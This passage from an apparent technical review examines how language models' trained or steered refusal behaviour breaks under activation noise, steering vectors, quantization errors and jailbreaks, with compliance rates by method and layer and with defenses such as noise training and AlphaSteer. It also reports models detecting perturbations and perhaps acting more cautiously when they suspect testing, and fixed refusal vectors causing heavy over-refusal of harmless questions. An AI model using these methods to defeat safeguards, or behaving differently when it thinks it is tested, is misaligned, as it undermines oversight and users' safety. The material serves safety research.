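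A survival radius measured on one prompt may therefore be too large or too small for another prompt that looks similar. The experiment does not show why the strengths differ, since the strength at which a concept appears depends on both the starting log-odds and the slope. If only the starting log-odds vary, the formula still works as long as the researcher measures S for each prompt. If the slopes vary too, the researcher also has to measure w for each prompt. Someone with access to the model's weights can do this with a gradient. Gao and colleagues' proof does not exclude this method, because it rules out only predictions based on the axis and the steering vector, and a gradient uses the whole model.

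### The best detector is not the best lever

The formula S = w·h + s₀ uses the vector w both to compute the log-odds of the safe concept from an activation and to determine how much a change in the activation alters the behavior. A convenient way to estimate w is to train a probe, a simple classifier that distinguishes the activations of refusals from those of compliant replies. This works only if the same vector can serve both purposes.

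Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions running from a good probe to the difference of means, and measured how well each one detected the concept and how strongly it steered the model. To make the comparison fair, they scaled each direction to change the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The best steering direction was always closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. When they repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, this held in 59 of 60 cases.

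The best probe direction can differ from the difference of means. Suppose the first entry of an activation contains the concept plus some noise, and the second contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the noise, so it points along (1, −1). The difference of means points along (1, 0), because only the first entry differs on average between activations with and without the concept. If later layers use only the first entry, the part of a push along (1, −1) that changes the second entry has no effect.

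For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21 to 64 percent of the steering effect of the difference of means. Anyone who tested a safe behavior by steering along such a probe would overestimate how hard it is to break and report too large a radius. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means. Some intermediate directions did 27 to 56 percent better than the difference of means, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering. The researchers did not test refusal. The standard refusal vector is a difference of means, so it should avoid the worst overestimates, though it may not be the most damaging direction.

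Probes can also make a model look too fragile. In the *Stories in Space* experiments, steering along a probe direction at one layer had little effect because later layers corrected for it. Steering at seven layers at once overcame the correction, while steering along a difference of means worked at a single layer. A radius based on a probe trained on one layer would therefore have been too small for disturbances at that layer, because the behavior was less sensitive than the probe suggested. But a radius measured at one layer could be too large for disturbances such as rounding errors, which affect every layer, because later layers may be unable to correct an error when they are also disturbed.

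A developer may also want to measure sensitivity on one model and apply the result to another. Sadeghi and Becker translated directions between models with a linear map. The translated probes kept 81 to 91 percent of their ability to detect the concept (measured above chance), while the translated steering vectors kept 44 to 93 percent of their effect. In 11 of 12 cases, the steering vector lost more than the probe. A probe that transfers well therefore doesn't guarantee that the survival radius will transfer too.

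### A perturbation may change how the model reads the prompt

So far the perturbation has changed only the prior, not the weight of the evidence in the prompt. But a perturbation might also make the model more easily swayed by hostile examples. In the belief dynamics model, this would mean a larger γ, the weight given to examples.

In the earlier illustrative model, steered at m = −1, a one-unit perturbation toward the unsafe persona leaves S = 4 − 0.8√N, which reaches zero at N = 25 hostile examples. If the same perturbation also raises γ from 0.8 to 1, S becomes 4 − √N and reaches zero at N = 16. The two cases are identical when the prompt contains no examples, so a test on short prompts could not distinguish them. Ignoring the increase in γ makes the calculated radius too large, and the error grows with the amount of hostile evidence. If the perturbation lowered γ instead, ignoring the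 change would make the radius too small.

The distinction between the two kinds of sensitivity also appears in decision theory. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, ask how much the expected cost of a decision can rise if part of a Bayesian model is slightly wrong. They treat two parts separately: the posterior, which describes what the analyst believes about an unknown parameter, and the likelihood, which describes what will happen for each value of the parameter. For a common family of distance measures, they show that

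posterior sensitivity ∝ standard deviation, across parameter values, of the expected cost

likelihood sensitivity ∝ average, across parameter values, of the standard deviation of the cost

with the same constant in both. As data accumulate and the posterior narrows to a single value, the first quantity goes to zero. The second usually does not, because the outcome remains uncertain even when the parameter is known.

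In the earlier factory example, suppose a sound part lasts a year with probability 0.9, a faulty one lasts a year with probability 0.2, and a part that fails within the year costs one unit. The sensitivities below omit the shared constant.

| Probability that the part is sound | Posterior sensitivity | Likelihood sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 0.998 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

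Inspecting a part more times almost eliminates the risk that comes from misjudging whether it is sound, but does not reduce the risk that sound parts fail more often than the inspector thinks.

In a language model, the latent concept corresponds to the parameter and the reply corresponds to the outcome. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a model in the safe concept always gives the safe answer. If a perturbation changes how the model replies within the safe concept, the reply can be unsafe even when S is very large. The survival radius measures only how sensitive the latent concept is to a perturbation, so it will be too large whenever the model's replies within a concept are sensitive too.

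Some evidence suggests that small perturbations leave a model's reading intact. The belief dynamics model needed only one value of γ per dataset, although that tested only perturbations along the steering vector. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) perturbed the activations of one of two sentences and asked easy questions, such as which sentence was about animals. All eight models answered perfectly until the perturbation passed a certain strength. A similar comprehension test could accompany any measurement of a survival radius. If comprehension starts to fail before the safe behavior does, the perturbation has changed more than the prior.

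### The model may react to being perturbed

A model generates its reply one token at a time and conditions each token on the earlier ones, so its behavior can change partway through a reply. Using a fixed survival radius ignores this possibility and assumes that the output simply follows from the perturbation.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models everyday questions while steering them toward unrelated topics. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it toward body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, but then, with the steering still on, wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

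With steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 percent of replies, while the four smaller models did so in less than 1 percent. None of the 7,892 replies without steering contained a restart. Recovery was most common at intermediate steering strengths, since weak steering left little to correct and strong steering made the text incoherent. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track after going off topic raised its recovery rate to 14.8 percent.

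Much of a steered model's self-correction may be a reaction to the off-topic text and not to the steering itself. An unsteered model given an off-topic opening to continue corrected itself 7 to 13.5 percent of the time. However, the improvement after a correction was larger than the presence of relevant text alone could explain. Switching off 26 internal features associated with self-correction also reduced the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 percent.

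If models recover from harmful perturbations in the same way, the formula underestimates the radius, but probably not by much. Suppose a perturbation would make a model comply with half of all harmful requests, and the model recovers in 3.8 percent of its replies. Compliance then falls to about 46 percent, which is equivalent to raising S by 0.15. In the illustrative example, where one steering unit moves S by 1.5, this adds 0.1 units to the radius. A recovery rate of 14.8 percent would add 0.4 units.

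Resistance could also undo a steered safety behavior. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish harmful from beneficial steering. A model that begins to refuse because of a steering vector might later "correct" itself and comply. A researcher who calculated S from only the first few tokens would miss this and report too large a radius. The study did not steer refusal, so how often this happens is unknown.

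Models can also detect perturbations that carry no meaning. Fornasiere and colleagues either added random noise to the activations of one sentence or set some of their entries to zero, a technique called dropout that is sometimes used in training. When asked which of two sentences had been disturbed, all eight models were about 80 percent accurate or better, and most reached 100 percent. With only one sentence to judge, most models reported a disturbance more often as its strength increased. At the strongest noise that left comprehension intact, most of them reported a disturbance at least 96 percent of the time, compared with at most 13 percent without noise.

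This ability could affect noise tests of safety. A model that recognizes noise in its activations might treat it as a sign of training or testing and behave more cautiously than in ordinary use. The measured radius would then be too large. This is still a hypothesis, because researchers asked the models about the noise but did not check whether it changed their behavior. An easy precaution is to run some tests with realistic disturbances, such as the rounding the developer plans to use, as well as with artificial noise.

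### Language models are imperfect Bayesians

By 2026 there was plenty of evidence that language models depart from Bayes' rule, by an amount that depends on the model and the task. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared models' stated probabilities with exact Bayesian answers in a game of twenty questions and a set of invented protein-classification problems. Models that answered without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact posterior when a formula existed and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When allowed to run code, they could also closely approximate posteriors that have no exact formula.

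Bigelow and colleagues measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly, without letting the model reason first. This is the setting in which models are least Bayesian, so the results may not carry over to models that reason before they reply. Even if reasoning improved a model's updating, it would not necessarily make the model safer, because a perturbation can also act on every token of the reasoning.

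Bayesian updating requires that beliefs not drift in a predictable direction. Suppose someone thinks the next toss of a coin has a 60 percent chance of being heads, and would raise this to 65 percent after a head and lower it to 52.5 percent after a tail. The probability-weighted average of the two future beliefs is 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 52.5 = 60 percent, the same as the current belief. Statisticians call this the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language models violated it. Filbry and colleagues also cite evidence that models weight examples according to their position in the prompt, and that they are Bayesian only on average over different orderings.

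The order of hostile examples may matter as well as their number. The calculation is also less reliable in long conversations. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing games with hidden information updated their internal beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way in the early rounds, but less so as the games went on.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a change in activations can act as a change of prior. In its experiment, a model recommended one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds while learning the user's preferences. The original model matched an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations about a third of the time, no better than chance. A version trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations matched them 84 percent of the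 time, and a version trained on the users' true choices matched them 69 percent of the time.

The researchers then tried to inject a prior, such as a strong preference for cheap flights. They averaged the activations from conversations in which the ideal assistant would hold that belief, and blended the average into the model's activations. If the injected prior worked as a prior should, the recommendation would change exactly when the ideal assistant's would. The Bayes-trained model met this standard 77 percent of the time and the model trained on true choices only 52 percent, where chance was 50 percent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

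An injected prior can therefore work partly as the theory predicts, though in this task only after special training. The intervention had to cover eight layers and 33 tokens, because a change at one layer and one token had no effect. Injecting the belief in the upper layers had no effect, even though a probe could still read the model's belief there, so a probe-based radius for those layers would be too small.

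These failures matter for the survival radius when the researcher uses the belief dynamics model to predict S for untested prompts, such as longer ones or ones with the examples in a different order. If the predicted S is too high or too low, the radius will be wrong in the same direction. On a prompt where the researcher has measured S, the radius can still be accurate even if the model weighs evidence badly, because the formula uses only S and its sensitivity to the activation, and neither depends on how the model arrived at S.

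### Why an average gives no guarantee for a single prompt

Bigelow and colleagues note that their model fits averages over many prompts better than it fits raw data. They compare this to research on human judgment, where a group's average can be close to optimal even when individuals are far from it. The model's close fit therefore applies to average behavior, and individual prompts may still differ widely.

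Averaging the safe probability across prompts can give a badly misleading radius. Suppose one steering unit of perturbation lowers S by 1.5 on every prompt, and S is 6 on nine prompts out of ten and −2 on the tenth. The average safe probability is 0.91, which corresponds to S = 2.3. Dividing by 1.5 gives a radius of 1.53 units, but nine-tenths of the prompts can withstand 4 units, and the rest fail without any perturbation.

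The result is worse if the researcher also estimates the slope from the averages. Most of the prompts lie on the flat part of the sigmoid curve, so a small perturbation barely changes the average probability. The log-odds calculated from that average fall by only 0.23 per unit instead of 1.5. Dividing 2.3 by 0.23 gives a radius of 10 units, two and a half times that of even the robust prompts. Measuring over a wider range would expose this error, because the average falls to one half at 3.85 units, but it would not reveal that a tenth of the prompts had failed from the start.

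Real prompts differ in this way. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory, the steering strength at which a word becomes most probable depends on the prompt, so even the useful range of strengths varies. Gao and colleagues likewise conclude that the overall trend in steering is measurable but the outcome for an individual prompt is hard to predict.

Repeated sampling can help identify the fragile prompts. Sadeghi and Becker asked their models factual questions several times each and compared wrong answers that a model repeated in at most two of five further samples with those it repeated in at least four. Steering toward "I don't know" raised the abstention rate by 18 to 44 percentage points in the first group, but by only 2 to 5 points in the second. A random vector with the same effect on neutral text also shifted the first group's rate, by 1 to 9 points. Answers that already varied between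 samples were easier to shift, as expected if they had smaller margins. The same method could flag requests that a model refuses inconsistently, but it can't rank those it refuses every time.

For a stronger assurance, a developer can calculate S and its gradient for each prompt separately and report the smallest radius or a low percentile instead of the average. The result still applies only to prompts like those in the sample. If the safety behavior holds on all of 300 randomly chosen prompts under a given perturbation, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it would fail on fewer than 1 percent of similar prompts. That may be enough for ordinary use, but an attacker who can try thousands of prompts needs only one on which the behavior fails.

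## What have activation-perturbation tests found about trained safety behavior?

Researchers can also measure fragility directly by disturbing a model's activations and counting how often it then carries out harmful requests. Most of these tests use models that refuse because of their training rather than a steering vector. Published harmful-compliance rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone range from under 5 percent to 99 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in how large the perturbation is, where researchers apply it, and what they count as a success.

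### Noise as long as the activation

Gu and colleagues tested 12 open models on the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. They added a random vector to the activation from which the model predicts each new token, testing every layer of each model separately. This produced 43,200 replies, and another language model, QwQ-32B, judged whether each was safe.

They describe the perturbations as small, but their own formula suggests otherwise. They draw each entry of a vector δ from a standard bell curve, then rescale the vector so that its entries have the same mean and standard deviation (sd) as those of the activation h:

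δ′ = mean(h) + [(δ − mean(δ)) / sd(δ)] · sd(h)

The squared length of a vector with d entries equals d·(mean² + sd²). Since δ′ and h have the same mean and standard deviation, they have the same length.

For example, the activation (4, 0, −2, 2) has a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 2.24 and a length of 4.90. If the random draw is (1, −1, 1, −1), rescaling turns it into (3.24, −1.24, 3.24, −1.24), which also has a length of 4.90.

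In a large model whose activation entries average close to zero, the added noise vector is nearly perpendicular to the original activation. The sum is about 41 percent longer than the original and points about 45 degrees away from it. After the next layer rescales this sum to a standard size, noise makes up half of its squared length, so the disturbance is hard to describe as minor.

The rescaling is meant to keep the output coherent. Without it, every random vector in a 4,096-dimensional model would have a length of about 64, however short the activation was. Gu and colleagues checked coherence with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Unscaled noise raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's replies about 700-fold, while rescaled noise lowered it from 886 to 702. But 886 is strangely high for undisturbed replies, so this is a weak check for that model. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct,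 rescaled noise raised perplexity from 4.0 to 7.8.

### Counting success at any layer

Gu and colleagues report two main measures. The peak-layer rate is the highest harmful-compliance rate among the individual layers. The any-layer rate is the share of requests for which the perturbation succeeds at one or more layers. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random perturbations gave a peak-layer rate of 41 percent and an any-layer rate of 96 percent. Before safety training, the same model's rates were 69 and 99 percent. The peak-layer rate shows a clear benefit from safety training, but the any-layer rate seems to show almost none.

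The any-layer rate is so high partly because Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, which gives each request 32 chances to fail. If every attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 10 percent, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.9³² = 0.97

In practice the same requests tend to fail at several layers, so the typical failure rate per layer must be somewhat higher than 10 percent to produce a total of 96.

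A separate count better shows how often a single perturbation works. For eight of the models, Gu and colleagues collected all 4,862 cases in which QwQ-32B confirmed that the original reply was safe and the perturbed one unsafe. Those models have 296 layers in total, which makes 29,600 attempts on 100 requests, so about 16 percent succeeded. This rate is slightly too low because it counts requests that a model would have carried out anyway as failed attempts.

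The any-layer rate is a reasonable measure of what an attacker could achieve with access to every layer and unlimited retries, but it is far too pessimistic for a developer who wants to know what one disturbance at one layer will do.

It also magnifies judging errors. QwQ-32B agreed with human labels on 79 percent of a test set of 100 replies. If a judge wrongly marked 3 percent of safe replies as unsafe, at random, then over 32 layers 62 percent of requests would count as broken even if the model had refused every time. Such errors must be rare for ordinary refusals, since very few of the safety-trained models' replies were marked unsafe before the perturbation, but garbled replies are harder to judge.

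Even at the peak layer, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct varied with the random seed, at 42, 56 and 65 percent across three seeds. The deliberately chosen perturbation reached 82 percent, so its advantage over random noise may be as small as 17 points or as large as 41. Both rates also rose with reply length, because each new token was perturbed and also depended on earlier tokens already affected by the noise.

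### Random directions at a fixed layer

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, found much lower rates. They added one random vector to the activations of every token in the prompt and reply, except special formatting tokens. They set the vector's length as a multiple of the average activation length at that layer. They used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, which covers ten categories of harm, and the models refused all of them without the added vector.

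Qwen3-8B judged the replies and was instructed to count incoherent ones as safe. Human reviewers agreed that 94 percent of the replies it marked harmful were harmful. False positives therefore cannot have inflated the rates by much, although the judge may have missed some harmful replies.

In the main test, Korznikov and colleagues tried 1,000 random directions at the middle layer of each model. They used vectors 0.75 times as long as the average activation for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.5 times as long for Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B, because at those sizes the models still scored almost as well as usual on a general-knowledge test. On average, Llama complied with 4.6 percent of harmful requests and Qwen with 3.8 percent. Llama's rate was 13 percent for fraud and deception and 0.1 percent for sexual content.

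The paper's abstract gives the range of compliance rates as 1 to 13 percent, but stronger perturbations sometimes pushed the rate higher. On a single request for bomb-making instructions, Llama's rate reached 18 percent with vectors twice as long as the activation. Falcon's rate peaked at 3 percent with vectors 0.75 times the activation's length, then fell with longer vectors as its replies became incoherent. At the most damaging strength, random vectors succeeded about a quarter of the time in Llama-3.1-70B, so model size offered no obvious protection.

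Even a rate of 4.6 percent is surprising if refusal depends on a single linear quantity such as S, because most random vectors are nearly perpendicular to the direction that matters. If every request had the same margin, the survival radius would have to be about 2 percent of the activation's length for 4.6 percent of these vectors to break the refusal. Alternatively, noise may disrupt the model in some way that the linear formula leaves out.

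Korznikov and colleagues favor the second explanation. They also steered Llama with 1,000 components from a sparse autoencoder, most of them representing harmless concepts, and the harmful-compliance rate was again 4.6 percent. The components that caused harmful compliance had almost no overlap with a known refusal direction. By contrast, the angle between the personality vectors discussed earlier and the refusal direction predicted the vectors' effect in most models. The lack of overlap is not decisive evidence, because refusal may be more sensitive to a different direction.

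Of the 1,000 components, 817 broke at least one request. Like the any-layer rate, this count is high partly because a single success in many attempts is enough. If successes were independent, with a 4.6 percent chance on each of 100 requests, 99 percent of components would have broken at least one. The actual share was lower because successes were concentrated in some components. The most damaging component broke 35 requests, while 183 components broke none.

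### Errors from faster computation

The perturbations so far were artificial, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, studied errors that developers introduce on purpose to make models cheaper to run. Some methods round activations to fewer bits, some set small entries to zero, and others replace complicated functions with polynomials so that a server can process encrypted prompts. The researchers kept the weights at full precision, so these errors are distinct from the weight rounding discussed earlier.

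They used all 520 AdvBench requests and classified the replies with a model from HarmBench, another safety benchmark. They found that this classifier sometimes mislabelled refusals as compliance, so they trained it further on 120 hand-labelled replies.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally carried out 0.2 percent of the requests. Rounding activations to 8 bits raised this to 33 or 42 percent, depending on the method, and rounding to 4 bits raised it to 47 or 55 percent. The polynomial methods gave rates between 21 and 58 percent.

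Setting entries to zero gives the clearest series, because the developer can choose how many to zero. Zhang and colleagues fitted a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.35 to the activations entering each layer's feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately). The second column below comes from that curve.

| Entries set to zero | Length of the error, relative to the activation | Perplexity on ordinary text | Harmful compliance |
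|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.05 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 2% | 8.05 | 5.0% |
| 25% | 9% | 8.09 | 28.9% |
| 50% | 27% | 8.57 | 57.1% |
| 90% | 74% | 206.47 | Almost 0% |

Removing a quarter of the entries barely changes perplexity because they are the smallest ones, but the model then carries out more than a quarter of harmful requests. A developer who checked only perplexity would miss this problem. So would one who tested safety only with 90 percent of the entries removed, because the model then produces nonsense.

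Zhang and colleagues also added random noise to ten models and recorded the level at which harmful compliance peaked. They conclude that models lose safety before they lose usefulness. The best evidence comes from models whose perplexity hardly moved. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful compliance rose from 1 to 57 percent while perplexity rose from 7.84 to 7.91. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, harmful compliance rose from 0 to 37 percent while perplexity rose from 5.74 to 5.81.

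Their most prominent example is less convincing. Noise raised harmful compliance in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.2 to 69 percent. They report almost no impact on utility, but perplexity rose from 8.05 to 14.79. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.075, which made the noise vector about 21 percent as long as the activation vector.

Errors did the most damage in the first few layers and very little when confined to the later layers. Korznikov and colleagues also found that late layers were the least vulnerable, but in their tests the middle layers were the most vulnerable. In the three safety-trained models that Gu and colleagues later retrained, the most vulnerable layer was between a third and just over halfway through the model.

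### How the judge changes the result

Liu and colleagues added random noise to the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They scored its replies to HarmBench requests with the HarmBench classifier, with Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and by counting the replies that did not open with a standard refusal phrase. They set the noise as a fraction of the activations' standard deviation. If the activations' entries average close to zero, this fraction is also roughly the length of the noise relative to that of the activations.

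| Noise level | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 5% | 9.6 | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| 8% | 12.3 | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| 10% | 15.9 | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| 12% | 22.3 | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

The three scores agree fairly well up to a noise level of 8 percent. At 12 percent they differ by almost 40 points, and the HarmBench score has started to fall while the other two are still rising. The model has probably begun to write incoherent text that contains no refusal and no useful help.

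An extreme case supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues rounded the weights and activations of Qwen2-7B-Instruct to 4 bits, which raised its perplexity from 8 to more than 3,000. The model's harmful compliance was then 100 percent by the refusal-phrase score, 72 percent by Llama Guard 3 and zero by the HarmBench classifier. If a survival radius is based on missing refusal phrases, a broken model counts as a dangerous one, so the radius could be much too small.

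With moderate noise, Qwen2-7B-Instruct was more stable than Llama. Noise at 15 percent raised Qwen's HarmBench score from 29.7 to 33.9 percent, an increase of 0.19 in the log-odds of harmful compliance. Noise at 10 percent raised Llama's log-odds by 1.06. But Qwen started with a much higher score, so it was less safe than Llama at every noise level up to 10 percent.

Liu and colleagues also cite *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz, 2025) as evidence that disturbing intermediate activations can reliably weaken refusal.

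### Why results for the same model differ

Three of these studies tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with random noise, and the shortest perturbation did the most harm. Zhang and colleagues got a rate of 69 percent with noise about 21 percent as long as the activation. Gu and colleagues got 41 percent with vectors as long as the activation, and Korznikov and colleagues got 4.6 percent with vectors three-quarters as long as the activation.

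The first result is high at least partly because Zhang and colleagues added noise to every layer, while the other two groups disturbed one layer at a time. Errors from 32 layers can accumulate, and later layers may fail to correct them because they are disturbed too.

The ninefold gap between the other two results is harder to explain. Gu and colleagues report the worst of 32 layers, whereas Korznikov and colleagues fixed the layer in advance. The two studies also used different requests and judges, and they perturbed different tokens. Korznikov and colleagues perturbed the whole prompt, which may have made the model more likely to misread the request and give a useless reply that counted as safe. The difference in vector length is unlikely to be the main cause, since even vectors twice as long as the activation gave Korznikov and colleagues only 18 percent on their bomb-making request. None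 of the studies varied these factors one at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown.

### Measuring the average effect of noise

Liu and colleagues also define a measure of robustness that needs no judge. Let θ be the list of a model's weights, and let f(θ) be its loss on safety data, which is higher when the model is less likely to give the desired safe reply. They call the average increase in loss under random noise the robustness gap:

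Rob(θ) = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ)

Here v contains one random number for each weight, drawn from a standard normal distribution, ρ sets the size of the noise, and E is the average over all draws of v. A larger gap means the safe replies are more fragile on average.

This measures something different from a survival radius, which depends on the slope of S in the worst direction. Random noise is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so linear effects cancel in the average and only the curvature of the loss remains.

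For a model with two weights and the loss f = 3θ₁² + θ₂², the gap is (3 + 1)ρ², or 0.04 when ρ = 0.1, whatever the values of the weights. If both weights equal 1, however, the worst perturbation of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.66. If the loss were linear, the gap would be zero whatever the slope. A small robustness gap is therefore good evidence that typical noise will do little harm to a model, but not that a perturbation in the worst direction will do little harm.

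The gap also applies to noise in the weights. This noise changes the activations by an amount that depends on the prompt, so there is no fixed conversion from ρ to a perturbation budget.

### Training models to withstand perturbations

After perturbations exposed these weaknesses, several groups developed latent adversarial training in 2024. This method adds harmful perturbations to a model's activations while training it to give safe replies, so the model has to learn to refuse even when its internal state is pushed toward compliance.

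*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examined how latent adversarial training changes the way Llama 2 7B represents refusal. It measured the differences between the model's activations on paired harmful and harmless instructions, then identified the directions that explain most of the variation in those differences. After latent adversarial training, two directions accounted for about 75 percent of the variation, significantly more than after ordinary safety training or adversarial training on the model's input vectors. According to the study, this concentration may make refusal more consistent, but it also means an attacker needs to disrupt fewer directions. The percentage does not measure how far an activation must move along those directions before refusal fails.

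Later methods mostly replaced deliberately harmful perturbations with random ones, which take less compute to generate. Gu and colleagues trained six models for only 20 steps with random noise in their vulnerable layers. They then averaged the new weights with the old ones, giving the new weights as much influence as possible without lowering accuracy on a common-sense test by more than 5 points.

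On requests where earlier perturbations had broken the models' safety behavior, the peak-layer rate fell from 60 to 28 percent in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 36 to 13 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35 to 30 percent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The retrained weights made up half of the average in the first two models but only a tenth in the third, which may explain why the method had little effect there.

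Zhang and colleagues report a far larger improvement. They trained ten models on about 74,000 examples of preferred and rejected replies, adding noise to the most sensitive early layers at the level that had done the most harm. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on the same kind of examples without noise still left a harmful-compliance rate of 62 percent under perturbation, while training with noise reduced it to 0.2 percent. Training with noise also protected against attacks through the prompt. One jailbreak that hides the request in a word puzzle succeeded 58 percent of the time after training without noise and 0.2 percent of the time after training with it.

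There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. When they made the training noise 10 percent larger, the rate under perturbation was 46 percent instead of 0.2 percent, a surprisingly sharp change for a method meant to make models less sensitive to the exact size of a disturbance. They also measured usefulness by perplexity on Wikipedia text, which would not show whether the model had started refusing harmless requests.

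Liu and colleagues propose zeroth-order refinement to shrink the robustness gap directly. "Zeroth-order" means that the method uses values of the loss without calculating gradients. Each step measures the loss after adding a small random change to the weights and again after subtracting it, then moves the weights in whichever direction gave the lower loss. They prove that one sufficiently small step reduces the expected gap if ordinary training has already brought the gradient of the loss to zero.

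Llama-3-8B-Instruct received 10 refinement steps after 100 steps of ordinary safety training. The refinement took about two and a half minutes, compared with 19 minutes for the ordinary training. With activation noise at 10 percent, ordinary training lowered the HarmBench score from 25.7 to 21.1 percent, and refinement of selected layers lowered it to 19.9 percent. The Llama Guard score fell from 37.3 to 26.0 percent and then to 23.7 percent, so most of the improvement came from the ordinary training. Refinement helped most under 4-bit rounding of weights and activations, where the Llama Guard score fell from 25.0 to 17.7 percent.

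By the HarmBench score, noise at 10 percent raised the log-odds of harmful compliance by 1.06 in the original model, 1.32 after ordinary safety training and 1.19 after refinement. Ordinary safety training seems to have given the model a larger margin without making it less sensitive to noise. Refinement reduced that sensitivity slightly, but not to its original level.

All three later methods trained against random disturbances, and the activation tests of the retrained models also used random disturbances, so these results do not show that the survival radius increased.

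## How well do steered safety behaviors hold up in experiments?

Some experiments on steered models add a vector to make the model safer and test whether the added safety lasts when conditions change. Others add a vector for another purpose and measure how much of the model's trained refusal it removes. The studies below vary the prompt, the steering magnitude or the examples used to build the vector. None of them adds a separate perturbation to a model whose refusal depends on steering, so they show how the safe log-odds S change but do not measure a survival radius.

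### Refusal steering that acts only on harmful requests

A fixed refusal vector can stop nearly every jailbreak, but it also makes the model much less useful. Sheng and colleagues tested one on three models, using 100 harmful questions and seven families of jailbreak attack, and the models resisted at least 99 percent of the attacks. But Llama-3.1-8B then answered only 4 percent of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 92 percent, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on school math problems fell from 96 to 1 percent.

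Their method, AlphaSteer, replaces the fixed vector with one that it computes from the activation:

h′ = h + λ·Δh

Here λ sets the strength and Δ is a matrix, which the researchers build in two steps. First they collect the activations of many harmless prompts and find the null space, the directions along which those activations have almost no component. Projecting an activation onto the null space removes nearly everything it has in common with harmless prompts. They then use least squares to find a matrix that turns what remains of each harmful activation into the refusal vector.

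In the earlier two-entry example, the average harmless activation is (1, 0), so the null space is the second entry. AlphaSteer multiplies the refusal vector (2, 1) by an activation's second entry, so it adds the whole vector to the average harmful activation, (3, 1), and nothing to the average harmless one. At full strength, both methods raise the log-odds of refusing the harmful instruction from 0.4 to 1.4. The fixed vector also raises the log-odds of refusing the harmless instruction from −0.6 to 0.4, so the model refuses it, but AlphaSteer leaves them at −0.6.

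The real results show the same contrast. Usefulness is the average score on four tests, covering over-refusal, general instructions and mathematics.

| Model | Measure | No steering | Fixed vector | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attacks resisted | 48% | 100% | 92% |
| | Usefulness | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Attacks resisted | 21% | 100% | 97% |
| | Usefulness | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
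| Gemma-2-9B | Attacks resisted | 25% | 99% | 98% |
| | Usefulness | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

A shift in the prior log-odds would affect every prompt equally, so it would not predict the AlphaSteer column. AlphaSteer works more like a change in the evidence, giving extra weight to features that harmful prompts have and harmless ones lack. Its effect also varied between attacks, raising Llama's resistance from 75 to 92 percent against one family of attacks and from 45 to 98 percent against another, log-odds shifts of 1.3 and 4.1.

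This selectivity probably makes the added safety more fragile. In the two-entry example, a disguised harmful request whose second entry is 0.3 receives only 30 percent of the refusal vector. A similar weakening may explain AlphaSteer's weakest result, in which Llama resisted only 63 percent of the attacks in one family, all of which the fixed vector stopped.

If an internal disturbance reaches the activation before AlphaSteer computes its vector, it can change that vector too. In the example, the slope of S with respect to the second entry is then 1.2 instead of 0.2, so the gradient is (0.4, 1.2), with a length of 1.26. The survival radius for the average harmful instruction is 1.4/1.26 = 1.11, compared with 3.13 for the fixed vector and 0.89 without steering. AlphaSteer adds as much to S as the fixed vector does, but it makes S more sensitive and so adds much less to the radius. This result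 follows from the linear assumption, and Sheng and colleagues did not test it. They also leave open whether AlphaSteer works on larger models and reasoning models.

### Vectors that push some prompts the wrong way

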